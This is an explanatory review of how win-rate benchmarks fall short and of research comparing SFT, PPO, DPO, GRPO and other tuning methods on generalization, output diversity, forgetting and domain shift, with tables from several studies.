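People also have preferences about sets of answers that don't apply to single answers. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a model for a random digit. Nobody prefers a 3 to a 5, but a model that answers 3 every time has failed at the task. A single picture of a male software engineer is as good as one of a female engineer, but a long series with only men shows a bias. Wang and colleagues modified DPO and IPO to learn from pairs of groups of answers. For the random-number task, they built about 3,000 pairs in which the preferred group followed a uniform distribution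 and the rejected group did not.

Win rates can measure variety if judges compare sets of outputs. In a user study from *It's Never Too Late* (2026), a paper on image generators, people saw two grids of four images each and chose the more varied one. Ten people judged each pair, and the paper reports the results as ordinary win percentages. The chat benchmarks could similarly have judges compare sets of stories, but this would require generating more outputs and using much longer judging prompts.

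### Other prompts, confidence and canceling differences

Variety is the clearest omission, but the formula has others, and they would remain even if the judges compared sets of answers.

The win rate averages only over prompts in $D$, so two models could write identical answers to all 805 AlpacaEval prompts and still answer questions about Swedish tax law differently. According to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), the AlpacaEval prompts reflect how people used the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. A good score on them is some evidence that a model will handle other requests well, since a model that explains bread dough well probably explains pastry well too. That inference depends on how the model generalizes, which an experimenter has to test with other prompts.

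Variety and generalization may be connected. Lochab and colleagues also consider a change in conditions that makes some of the correct answers unusable. They prove that, in the worst case, a model keeps the most probability on usable answers if it spreads probability evenly over all the correct ones. B still writes an acceptable story 99% of the time if the change rules out one of its 100 stories, but A never does if the change rules out its only one. The proof holds the policy fixed while the set of acceptable answers shrinks, whereas a real model would respond to a new prompt. The result is therefore a reason to suspect that A is more fragile, but it doesn't predict how a narrow chatbot will do on unfamiliar prompts.

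Win rates can also hide differences in confidence, but for a different reason. Suppose two models answer a question about when a bridge opened. One gives 1932 a probability of 95%, and the other gives it 55%. Under the nearly deterministic sampling settings in *RainbowPO*, both would write 1932, and the judge would read the same text. The $\pi$ in the formula is the model's distribution under the benchmark's sampling settings, which can differ a lot from its full distribution. With a top-p of 0.1, even model B would write only about ten of its 100 stories, if each began with a different token. A model that is prone to nonsense at a higher temperature could get the same score as one that isn't.

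A model can also state its confidence in words, which the judge reads. But "I'm 90% sure" is well calibrated only if about 90% of the answers that come with this phrase are right. Checking this requires comparing many such answers with an answer key, which the win rate doesn't do. A judge that favors a confident tone may even raise the score of a model that is often wrong.

Finally, gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others. If a benchmark has equal numbers of coding and writing prompts, a model that wins 90% of the time on coding and 50% on writing has the same overall score as one that wins 70% on both. Or suppose two models each win on 322 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, a score of 40%. They might win on exactly the same prompts or on none of the same ones. If they have no wins in common, the judge's verdicts on them differ on 644 prompts, or 80% of the benchmark. Experimenters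 could report this overlap without running new evaluations, since they already have the verdicts.

Two answers can also win for different reasons. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits what a judge rewards into "desirability", which includes trustworthiness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which does. A short, reliable answer might then win as often as a long one with more information and more mistakes.

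### The argument that only win rate counts

The best argument for the win rate is a proof by Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, that a form of it is the only evaluation of a model that respects both the preferences and the prevalences in the preference data.

To collect preference data, someone draws a prompt from a distribution, draws two answers to it, and records which one a judge prefers. Each outcome has a fixed probability. In this analysis, an evaluation is any rule that turns a model into a number. To respect preferences, the rule must score an answer higher the more often judges prefer it to a given alternative. To respect prevalences, it must weight each prompt, each comparison answer and each of the model's own answers in proportion to how often it occurs.

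These two conditions leave little freedom. Counting everything by its frequency makes the evaluation an average of some value over prompts, model answers and comparison answers. Respecting preferences means that this value has to rise with the probability of winning. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\,h\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big]$$

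where $h$ is any increasing function. With $h(p) = p$, this is the ordinary win rate. With the log-odds as $h$, and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, it is the average reward minus a constant, so the reward that PPO maximizes belongs to the same family.

The theorem is a strong argument against some popular substitutes for win rate, such as ranking accuracy, the share of stored answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. A model could rank every pair correctly and still mostly write a third answer that is worse than both. Diversity is not a substitute either, because a model that writes random characters is extremely diverse. Win rate covers everything that matters on average for a user who reads one answer per prompt, asks the kinds of questions in the benchmark, and wants only the answer that the judge would prefer.

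Few users fit that description completely, and the theorem's conditions explain why the win rate is not enough for the others. The theorem requires an evaluation to be linear in the policy, which means counting the model's answers in proportion to their frequency. Any evaluation that meets this condition gives models A and B the same score. This assumption excludes measures of variety, so the theorem cannot show that the difference between A and B is unimportant. One can accept the condition for measuring how good a typical answer is but reject it for measuring how a model behaves over many answers.

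More than one evaluation satisfies the theorem, and two models can tie on one but not on another. Suppose one model's answers win 70% of the time on every prompt, while another's win 50% of the time on half the prompts and 90% on the rest. Both have an ordinary win rate of 70%, but if $h$ is the log-odds, the first model scores 0.85 and the second 1.10.

Preference pairs do not record whether an answer is true, so no evaluation built from them alone can measure calibration. They also come from one distribution of prompts, so a win rate on legal questions must be measured separately. The theorem assumes that judges compare single answers. If they compared sets of ten stories, the same reasoning would presumably lead to a win rate over sets, and A and B could then receive different scores.

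Two models with the same win rate can also differ in how often they fail badly. Suppose every answer from one model has a 70% chance of winning. A second model gives an answer that always loses 20% of the time, and an answer with an 87.5% chance of winning the other 80% of the time. Both models have a 70% win rate, but the second is riskier for someone who needs to avoid the worst answers.

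## Does reinforcement learning generalize further than supervised fine-tuning, and does it cost variety?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning differ more than any two preference losses do, so comparing them should be the easiest way to find effects that win rates don't capture. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared the two on unfamiliar inputs and measured how varied the answers were. They reported a trade-off in which reinforcement learning generalized better than SFT but made the answers less varied.

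### The experiment

Kirk and colleagues trained the base model LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned it on about 120,000 posts with summaries to produce the SFT model. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and ran PPO starting from the SFT model, with a beta of 0.05.

They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 summaries of a post and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. This method uses the same kind of reward model as PPO but doesn't train the SFT model any further, so it helps separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of reinforcement learning.

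The in-distribution test used unseen Reddit posts, and the out-of-distribution test used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared each summary with a reference summary, and the generalization gap was the win rate on Reddit minus the win rate on news. Kirk and colleagues chose learning rates using only Reddit data, so the news articles did not influence which models they tested.

The study's second task was instruction following. It used existing SFT and PPO models from AlpacaFarm, a research project that had also started from LLaMA 7B. The models were tested on three sets of prompts: new ones written by the same procedure as the training prompts, the AlpacaEval prompts, and "sequential instructions" with several steps each, such as summarizing the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. Their answers were compared with those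 of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. That model had also written the SFT examples, so an SFT model that imitated it perfectly would score only 50%.

### Win rates on unfamiliar inputs

On both Reddit posts and news articles, best-of-16 had the highest win rate, followed by PPO and then SFT. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. PPO therefore beat SFT on news because it wrote better summaries in general, not because it lost less when the domain changed.

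Best-of-16 and SFT had the same gap, which suggests that the reward model didn't become much worse at picking good summaries on news, since best-of-16 would then have lost more than SFT did. The reward model agreed with human preferences 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries. People also agree with one another less often about the news summaries, so Kirk and colleagues think the reward model may have lost no real accuracy. They think best-of-16 did worse on news only because the SFT model generated worse summaries to choose from.

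In the instruction task, PPO performed best on all three prompt sets, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. The gaps were about the same on AlpacaEval, but on the sequential instructions PPO's performance dropped much less than SFT's. The sequential-instruction result is the main evidence for the claim that reinforcement learning has a larger advantage on less familiar inputs, but it comes from one set of prompts and one pair of models that another team had trained.

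The generalization gap can also mislead when one model starts from a higher score. A model that drops from 50% to 30% has a gap of 20 points, while one that drops from 20% to 5% has a smaller gap of 15 points despite losing three quarters of its wins. Kirk and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 compare the models' answers directly. The win rates of PPO and best-of-16 against SFT were each about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the in-distribution prompts, an advantage that the gap had not shown. They still describe the results as mixed after controlling for in-distribution performance, with reinforcement learning similar to SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts.

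Two features of the judging weaken the evidence further. The PPO models tended to write longer answers, and the win rates had no correction for length, so some of PPO's lead on instructions may come from the judge's taste for long answers. Kirk and colleagues also checked GPT-4 against people on 25 inputs from each summarization test set, with two people judging each summary:

| Win rate against the reference | PPO, Reddit | SFT, Reddit | PPO, news | SFT, news |
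|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| People | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

GPT-4 preferred PPO's summary to the reference on six of the 25 news articles and SFT's summary on two. The human evaluators saw no difference between the models on news. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but the human judgments don't support PPO's lead outside the training domain.

The ranking held for a second family of base models. Kirk and colleagues trained OPT models of five sizes on part of the Reddit data, such as short posts, and tested them on the rest, such as long ones. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, best-of-N again came first, PPO second and SFT last, both in and out of distribution. The judge here was another reward model trained on human preferences from the same collection, so it may give high scores to the same kinds of text as the reward models used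 for PPO and best-of-N.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the generalization error of a policy trained with RLHF. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so four times as much data would halve it. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features well. Bounds of this kind apply to new examples from the same source as the training data, so they don't predict how well a model trained on Reddit will summarize the news.

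### Three measures of variety

To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs at a temperature of 1, which samples from the model's full distribution. They then applied three measures, each of which gives a set of texts a single score. In slides about the paper, they describe these as measures of form, topic or content, and logic.

The measure of form is called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. One could simply divide the number of different n-grams by the total number, but longer texts would then get lower scores, because words inevitably recur. EAD instead divides the number of different n-grams, $N$, by the number one would expect from $C$ random draws out of a vocabulary of size $V$, where $C$ is the total number of n-grams:

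$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

The denominator is calculated the same way as model B's expected 9.6 distinct stories in ten draws. Suppose 16 summaries contain 640 tokens in total and the vocabulary has 50,000. Drawing 640 tokens at random would give about 636 different ones. If the summaries contain 320 different tokens, the score is about 0.50. If they are 16 copies of one summary with 32 different tokens, the score is about 0.05. Kirk and colleagues averaged the scores for sequences of one to five tokens.

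The measure of content uses Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For a set of $K$ texts with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Sixteen summaries make 120 pairs. Identical summaries score 0, and summaries that use different words for the same content score close to 0, even if their EAD is high.

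The measure of logical diversity uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kirk and colleagues applied it to pairs of sentences from different summaries. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it, so "She left her boyfriend" and "She is still with her boyfriend" count as diverse, even though at least one of them must misreport the post.

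Each measure $D$ gives two scores. If $y_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th summary of input $i$, they are

$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D\big(\{y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,16}\}\big), \qquad \text{cross-input} = D\big(\{y_{1,1},\,y_{2,1},\dots,y_{500,1}\}\big)$$

A model that writes one fixed but fitting summary for each post has very low per-input diversity and can still have high cross-input diversity.

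### How much variety PPO lost

With LLaMA, PPO had much lower per-input diversity than SFT in form and content, but the NLI scores showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues plotted these results and printed exact scores for the OPT models. At 6.7 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Measure | Per-input, SFT | Per-input, PPO | Cross-input, SFT | Cross-input, PPO | Cross-input, best-of-64 |
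|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Sixteen copies of a summary that repeats no phrases would have an EAD of about 0.06, so PPO's score of 0.07 means the model wrote almost the same summary every time, even at a temperature of 1.

The evidence for lower diversity across inputs is much weaker. With LLaMA, PPO scored slightly below SFT on diversity of form and content. Kirk and colleagues call this the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes mode collapse across inputs. With the smallest OPT model, PPO scored clearly lower than SFT on the Sentence-BERT measure (0.63 versus 0.73). But with the largest OPT model, PPO and SFT tied on all three measures, as the table shows.

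Best-of-16 chooses answers with a reward model, yet its cross-input diversity in form and content was as high as SFT's or higher. Choosing answers this way is therefore not enough to cause the small loss of diversity seen with LLaMA. Best-of-16 also had a higher win rate than PPO on these summaries, so at least in this experiment, win rate could rise without answers to different posts becoming more alike.

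Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty would preserve variety. They tried betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that higher values lowered both the win rate and per-input diversity. This is puzzling because the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem approaches the SFT model as beta grows. The high-beta runs presumably ended far from that solution, but Kirk and colleagues don't explain the result.

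All of these diversity results come from summarization. In initial experiments with the AlpacaFarm models, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that the measures work better on short texts than on long answers, and that the comparison was distorted because the PPO answers were longer. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that PPO can make a summarizer produce nearly the same summary of a post each time, but it doesn't show that the same happens with a chatbot.

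Some earlier observations of chat models suggested the opposite. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, reports more mode collapse in OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), than in text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. The models may differ in much besides the training algorithm, so this comparison is less informative than a controlled one, but it suggests that SFT can also produce a model whose outputs have little variety.

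### Card games and street directions

Later experiments found a larger difference in generalization, though on tasks where a program checks the answer. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In the first, the model sees four playing cards and must combine their values into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. In the second, the model follows instructions to navigate a city. It answers with compass directions such as "northeast" in training, and with relative ones such as "slightly left" in the OOD test. The prompt always states the current rule.

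Chu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT, then continued from the same checkpoint with either PPO or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. They also tested changes in appearance by training on black cards and testing on red ones, and training on routes in New York and testing in other cities.

| OOD test | Before (%) | After PPO (%) | After more SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
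| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Directions as text, relative | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Directions with images, relative | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Directions with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

PPO improved every score, while further SFT lowered them all. Lost navigation skill alone can't explain the drop from 80.8% to 1.3%, because guessing among a few possible moves would score far higher. The model most likely kept answering in compass directions regardless of what the prompt asked for.

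PPO's gains on the new card values are small, and they depend on how many times the model's answer is checked during training. After each attempt, a program checks the equation and the model can try again. PPO training raised the score on the new values by 6.0 points with ten checks per problem, but by only 0.5 with one. On the card images, SFT never matched PPO on the original rule, even after ten more runs with other settings, so that comparison is between a model that learned the task and one that learned it less well.

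PPO also needed the right amount of SFT beforehand. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT, the base model produced such long, unfocused responses that the program couldn't extract answers to reward, and every run failed. PPO also did not restore the lost OOD performance when they started from a checkpoint with too much SFT.

### Whether better data closes the gap

SFT may have failed in the card game because the rule never changed during training. If every training prompt says a king counts as 10, a model can imitate the examples perfectly without using the rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization (2025)* attributes most of the apparent memorization to such "frozen prompts". In its experiments on decision-making tasks, varying the instructions made SFT models follow changed rules, and adding written-out reasoning to the examples helped them with harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched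 or exceeded reinforcement learning.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also reports that SFT can generalize as well as reinforcement learning, given enough data from an appropriate source. It cites Ren and colleagues, who found that SFT on long chains of reasoning can improve performance in other domains, depending on training length, data quality and the base model's capability. A test of SFT that stops too early or uses poor examples could therefore make the method look worse than it is. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, accepts that reinforcement learning generalizes better and proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap.

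These results are good evidence against the claim that SFT can only memorize. They don't explain why Chu and colleagues' PPO runs improved on new rules even though those runs also trained on a single rule. Reinforcement learning may generalize better from narrow data. If so, the choice of algorithm would matter most to developers who can't collect varied examples.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models (2026)* lists findings on both sides of this question. In one, training on as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning scores, which suggests that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sometimes teaches little more than a format. Other studies in the survey found that SFT before reinforcement learning helps mainly when the base model is weak and can hurt when it is strong. A comparison of the two methods on one base model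 may therefore not hold for another.

### What the model forgets

A tuned model can also lose abilities unrelated to its new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this loss in models that had learned the new task equally well, so their design is closer to a comparison at equal win rates than Kirk and colleagues' design. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. GRPO rewarded correct answers, with no KL penalty. They varied the settings across dozens of models and, for each method, plotted the best trade-off between the new task and older abilities such as general knowledge and programming.

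Older abilities stayed nearly unchanged under GRPO as the score on the new task rose, but they declined under SFT. The decline was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss in older abilities. The same pattern appeared in a simulated robot that learned to pick up a can.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting under either method was the KL divergence between the original model and the tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for any measure of how much the model's parameters had changed. In the language models, it explained 71%.

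To see why reinforcement learning might stay closer to the original model, suppose that model gives three correct solutions to a problem probabilities of 30%, 10% and 10%, and wrong answers the remaining 50%. If training only removes the wrong answers, the solutions rise to 60%, 20% and 20%, and the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. No policy that is always correct can be closer. If SFT instead teaches the model to always give the third solution, the model is equally accurate, but the divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct policy available. The proof uses the divergence of the new policy from the old one, but the divergence of the old policy from the new one was a slightly better predictor of forgetting.

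The next experiments imply that SFT is not inherently more destructive than reinforcement learning. In the image task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels required the smallest change to the model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. This supports the view that the data matter more than the algorithm. It also makes the advice to use an "appropriate source" more specific, since examples that the model might have written itself should do less damage.

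Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning benefits from its wrong answers, as Lai and colleagues had proposed in a study of forgetting. On the science questions, a version of reinforcement learning that learned only from correct answers preserved older abilities about as well as GRPO did. SimPO, an offline method, learned from pairs of correct and incorrect answers from other sources but behaved like SFT. In this experiment, then, the important difference was between online and offline training. The experiment covered one task and one small model, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether the relation between KL divergence and forgetting holds for the largest models.

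The closest correct policy also keeps the three solutions in their original proportions, so reinforcement learning of this kind should preserve variety among correct answers. This seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding that PPO produced nearly identical summaries. The results may differ because their reward model gave graded scores, which favor the single best summary, whereas a right-or-wrong reward is the same for every correct solution. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting rather than variety, so their experiments cannot confirm this explanation.

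## Do DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO differ when the domain changes?

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, GRPO preserved a model's earlier abilities better than SimPO, an offline method. If this difference between online and offline methods holds more widely, models tuned with DPO and GRPO should also behave differently on prompts from a new domain. Karouzos and colleagues tested this with five algorithms and three changes of domain. Three of the algorithms tied on news articles, although their scores on Reddit posts were up to 46 points apart.

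### The three tests

Each test has a source domain and a target domain. The source domain has human preference judgments to train on, while the target domain has prompts and ordinary answers but no judgments. The first test moves from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news from CNN and the Daily Mail, as Kirk and colleagues' test did. The second moves from questions on a Reddit forum for engineers to questions on one for cooks. The third moves from harmful requests about cybercrime to harmful requests about violence and physical injury.

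Karouzos and colleagues trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO or GRPO, normally after an SFT stage. For summaries and forum questions, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each answer with a human-written one. For harmful requests, the safety score was the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag.

They compared the judge with human annotators on 60 forum answers per domain. The judge agreed with individual annotators 62% to 80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.22 to 0.55 between the judge and the annotators. The check did not cover summaries, where the algorithms differ most.

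### Equal on news, far apart on Reddit

These are the win rates for Llama when both stages used only Reddit data:

| Model | Reddit (%) | News (%) | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO score within 1.6 points of one another on news, but on Reddit one of these models beats the human summary on nine posts out of ten and another on fewer than half.

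Compared with SFT alone, DPO gained 22 points on news, GRPO 23 and PPO 24, so training on Reddit preferences helped with news about equally under all three. DPO also gained 30 points on Reddit, where GRPO gained three. This suggests that DPO's gap between Reddit and news is large because it did so well on Reddit, though Karouzos and colleagues see the gap as a sign of brittleness and suspect that the model overfitted to cues specific to Reddit. On these results, DPO would be the best choice for anyone who needs one model for both kinds of text.

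PPO's negative gap isn't a good result either. The model was trained on Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on Reddit preferences, yet it scored 15 points below the SFT model on Reddit, about the same as the untrained model. Karouzos and colleagues think this is partly due to forgetting, meaning that the model lost some of the skill at summarizing Reddit posts that it had gained from SFT. A small or negative gap can therefore come from getting worse on the training domain as well as from getting better on the new one.

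The training settings may also explain some of the pattern. DPO's learning rate was ten times that of PPO and GRPO, so GRPO's three-point gain on Reddit may only mean that it had moved less far from the SFT model. Equal learning rates wouldn't guarantee equal steps, because the losses are so different. Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided this problem by searching over learning rates for each method, whereas this study lists one configuration per method.

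The offline methods were also trained on Reddit without the SFT stage. DPO still won 85.2% of comparisons on Reddit, but its news score fell by about 20 points, from 58.1% to 38.3%. Switching from DPO to GRPO or PPO would have changed the news score by less than two points. Across the versions with and without SFT, the gaps between Reddit and news scores were 30 and 38 points for KTO and 17 and 26 for ORPO. All of these gaps are much larger than GRPO's, so the offline methods at least share a tendency to score far better on Reddit than on news.

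With OLMo, even that tendency depends on the SFT data. Training on Reddit data alone left OLMo's DPO model with a win rate of about 41% on both Reddit and news, almost the same as the untrained model. The gap was close to zero because DPO had hardly changed the win rates. When SFT included both Reddit and news summaries, DPO reached 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news, a gap of 21 points. GRPO reached 72.5% and 55.9%.

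DPO had a larger generalization gap than GRPO but still beat it by 11 points on news. The same happened with Llama after mixed SFT, where DPO scored 68.5% on news, GRPO 60.7% and PPO 58.1%. Among these algorithms, DPO ranks last by generalization gap but first by performance in the new domain.

### Preferences from a teacher model

The target domain had no preference judgments, so Karouzos and colleagues created them using a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, called the teacher. The teacher wrote three summaries of each news article. Each of these became the preferred answer in a training pair, and the original human-written summary became the rejected one. Such machine-made judgments are called pseudo-labels.

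SFT trained the model to reproduce the teacher's summaries. DPO and ORPO trained it on the preference pairs, and KTO used the answers from those pairs, each labeled good or bad. With PPO and GRPO, the model generated its own summaries, and a reward model trained on the pairs scored them. The next table shows Llama's results on news. The per-input diversity scores follow Kirk and colleagues' procedure, using EAD for wording and Sentence-BERT for content.

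| | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pseudo-labels** | | | | | | |
| News win rate (%) | 83.4 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 61.4 | 80.2 |
| Diversity of wording | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Diversity of content | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| **Reddit data only** | | | | | | |
| Diversity of wording | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
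| Diversity of content | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

With pseudo-labels, DPO and GRPO have similar win rates from a judge, but GRPO's summaries vary much more in content. The average cosine similarity between two summaries of the same article is 0.93 for DPO and 0.75 for GRPO.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity. Their results with pseudo-labels are consistent with this, but their results with Reddit data are mixed. With Reddit data, PPO produces the least varied content, slightly below DPO. KTO, an offline method, produces more varied content than GRPO. The two online methods, PPO and GRPO, also use less varied wording than every offline method. PPO's low scores agree with Kirk and colleagues' finding that PPO makes a summarizer repeat itself, although their model was far more repetitive.

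Even with pseudo-labels, reinforcement learning seems to have added diversity to a model that had already lost it, rather than preserved it. Both training stages used the teacher's data, so GRPO presumably started from an SFT model much like the one in the table, whose diversity of content was 0.07. It ended at 0.25 with a slightly lower win rate. PPO ended at 0.22, but its summaries were much worse, with a win rate 22 points lower.

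The SFT column also shows that training on the teacher's summaries was the main cause of the collapse, since SFT alone, with no preference algorithm, produced the same low diversity as DPO, KTO and ORPO. In another version of the experiment, Llama first learned from human-written news summaries and then trained on Reddit preferences. Content diversity was 0.30 or 0.31 for SFT and all five algorithms. The algorithms therefore differed in diversity after some SFT stages but not others.

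The teacher's influence is visible in the summaries. Karouzos and colleagues compared summaries of three articles, about food trends, the Greek island of Kefalonia, and video technology in football. The DPO model trained on Reddit data gave blunt advice about the food fads and mentioned a stray cat in its summary of the travel article. The DPO model trained on pseudo-labels began all three summaries with "The article discusses" and continued with what the author argues, advises or describes. Overall, about 10% of its summaries followed this template.

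The judge did not penalize the template because it evaluated one article at a time, and "The article discusses the latest food trends" is an acceptable opening for a single summary. The per-input scores above would not reveal the template either.

How much the collapse matters depends on the use. Karouzos and colleagues recommend pseudo-labels when reliability is more important than variety. They consider the lower logical diversity under pseudo-labels desirable for summarization, because summaries of the same article that contradict one another can't all be accurate. A writer who wants several different drafts would find the same model unsuitable.

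The high win rates also involve a circularity. Training with pseudo-labels teaches a model to favor the teacher's style over the human summary, and the test measures how often the judge prefers the model's summary to the human one. In a sample of news pairs, the same judge preferred the teacher's summary 96.5% of the time. The four models that learned directly from the teacher's summaries also won 95% to 97% of comparisons on Reddit, more than the DPO model trained on human judgments of Reddit summaries. Those four had not trained on any Reddit posts, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-5-nano prefers Llama-3.3-70B's writing style in any domain.

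### How much the adaptation data matter

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data used to adapt a model often matter more than the choice of algorithm. Compared with training on Reddit data, pseudo-labels raised the news score by 20 points for DPO and 21 for GRPO. With pseudo-labels, every method except PPO scored between 78% and 83%.

The pseudo-labeled set was also larger, with 287,000 articles compared with 92,000 Reddit pairs. To rule out size as the explanation, a second round of training used only 10% of the pseudo-labeled data. The news scores were 83.7% for SFT, 77.1% for DPO, 84.4% for KTO and 82.6% for ORPO, all within 1.5 points of the results with the full set. A fairly small number of the teacher's summaries is apparently enough to teach its style.

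The order of training also had large effects. SFT on news followed by SFT on Reddit gave a news score of 56.4%, while the reverse order gave 35.2%. It is odd that training on the target domain last led to a lower score there. Late adaptation may damage the summarizing skill learned on Reddit, but this is only a conjecture. DPO after SFT on news scored 56.8% on news and 67.8% on Reddit. Adding a round of SFT on Reddit between the two stages raised these scores to 65.6% and 91.9%. A comparison of algorithms could easily come out differently if only one of them received this extra stage.

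### From engineers to cooks

The large gaps disappear on the forum questions. DPO's gap was nearly 32 points on summaries, but its gaps on questions were −0.7 and 2.1 when Llama was trained on the engineering forum. The two figures again cover training with and without SFT. GRPO's gap was −7.1, meaning it did better on cooking than on engineering, but the untrained model's gap was almost the same. Most of the models trained only on engineering answers won between 58% and 62% of comparisons on cooking, close to the untrained model's 61%.

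The algorithms may have tied because users of the two forums value the same qualities. A clear, direct answer works in both, while a good news summary needs a style that a model doesn't learn from Reddit posts. The change of forum would then be a milder shift than the one from Reddit to news, and we can infer little from the tie about how the algorithms would handle a harder shift.

The automated judges' scores may also miss differences between answers. One user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavor or do something else. The DPO model trained on engineering answers explained that they keep the bird from sticking, soak up fat and prevent smoke and flare-ups. A model whose SFT stage included cooking answers wrote about stock, herbs and gravy. Automated judges often rated such answers as similarly helpful, although a cook would notice that the first focuses on managing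 heat.

Karouzos and colleagues therefore wrote a second judging prompt, in which they told the judge to act as a culinary critic and consider whether an answer used kitchen terms and avoided engineering jargon. Some of the gaps changed under this prompt even though the answers were the same, so an algorithm's apparent ability to generalize depended partly on the judge's instructions.

### Harmful requests of a new kind

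Developers can't collect examples of every harmful request in advance, so they need safety training to work on unfamiliar prompts too. When the domain changed from cybercrime to violence, Karouzos and colleagues found that using pseudo-labels again mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The moderation tool passed 33% of the untrained Llama's answers about violence and 96% of those from a KTO model trained with pseudo-labels. This score only measures the share of answers that the tool didn't flag, so a model that refused everything would get 100%. Karouzos and colleagues consider KTO the best compromise between safety and robustness when pseudo-labels aren't used.

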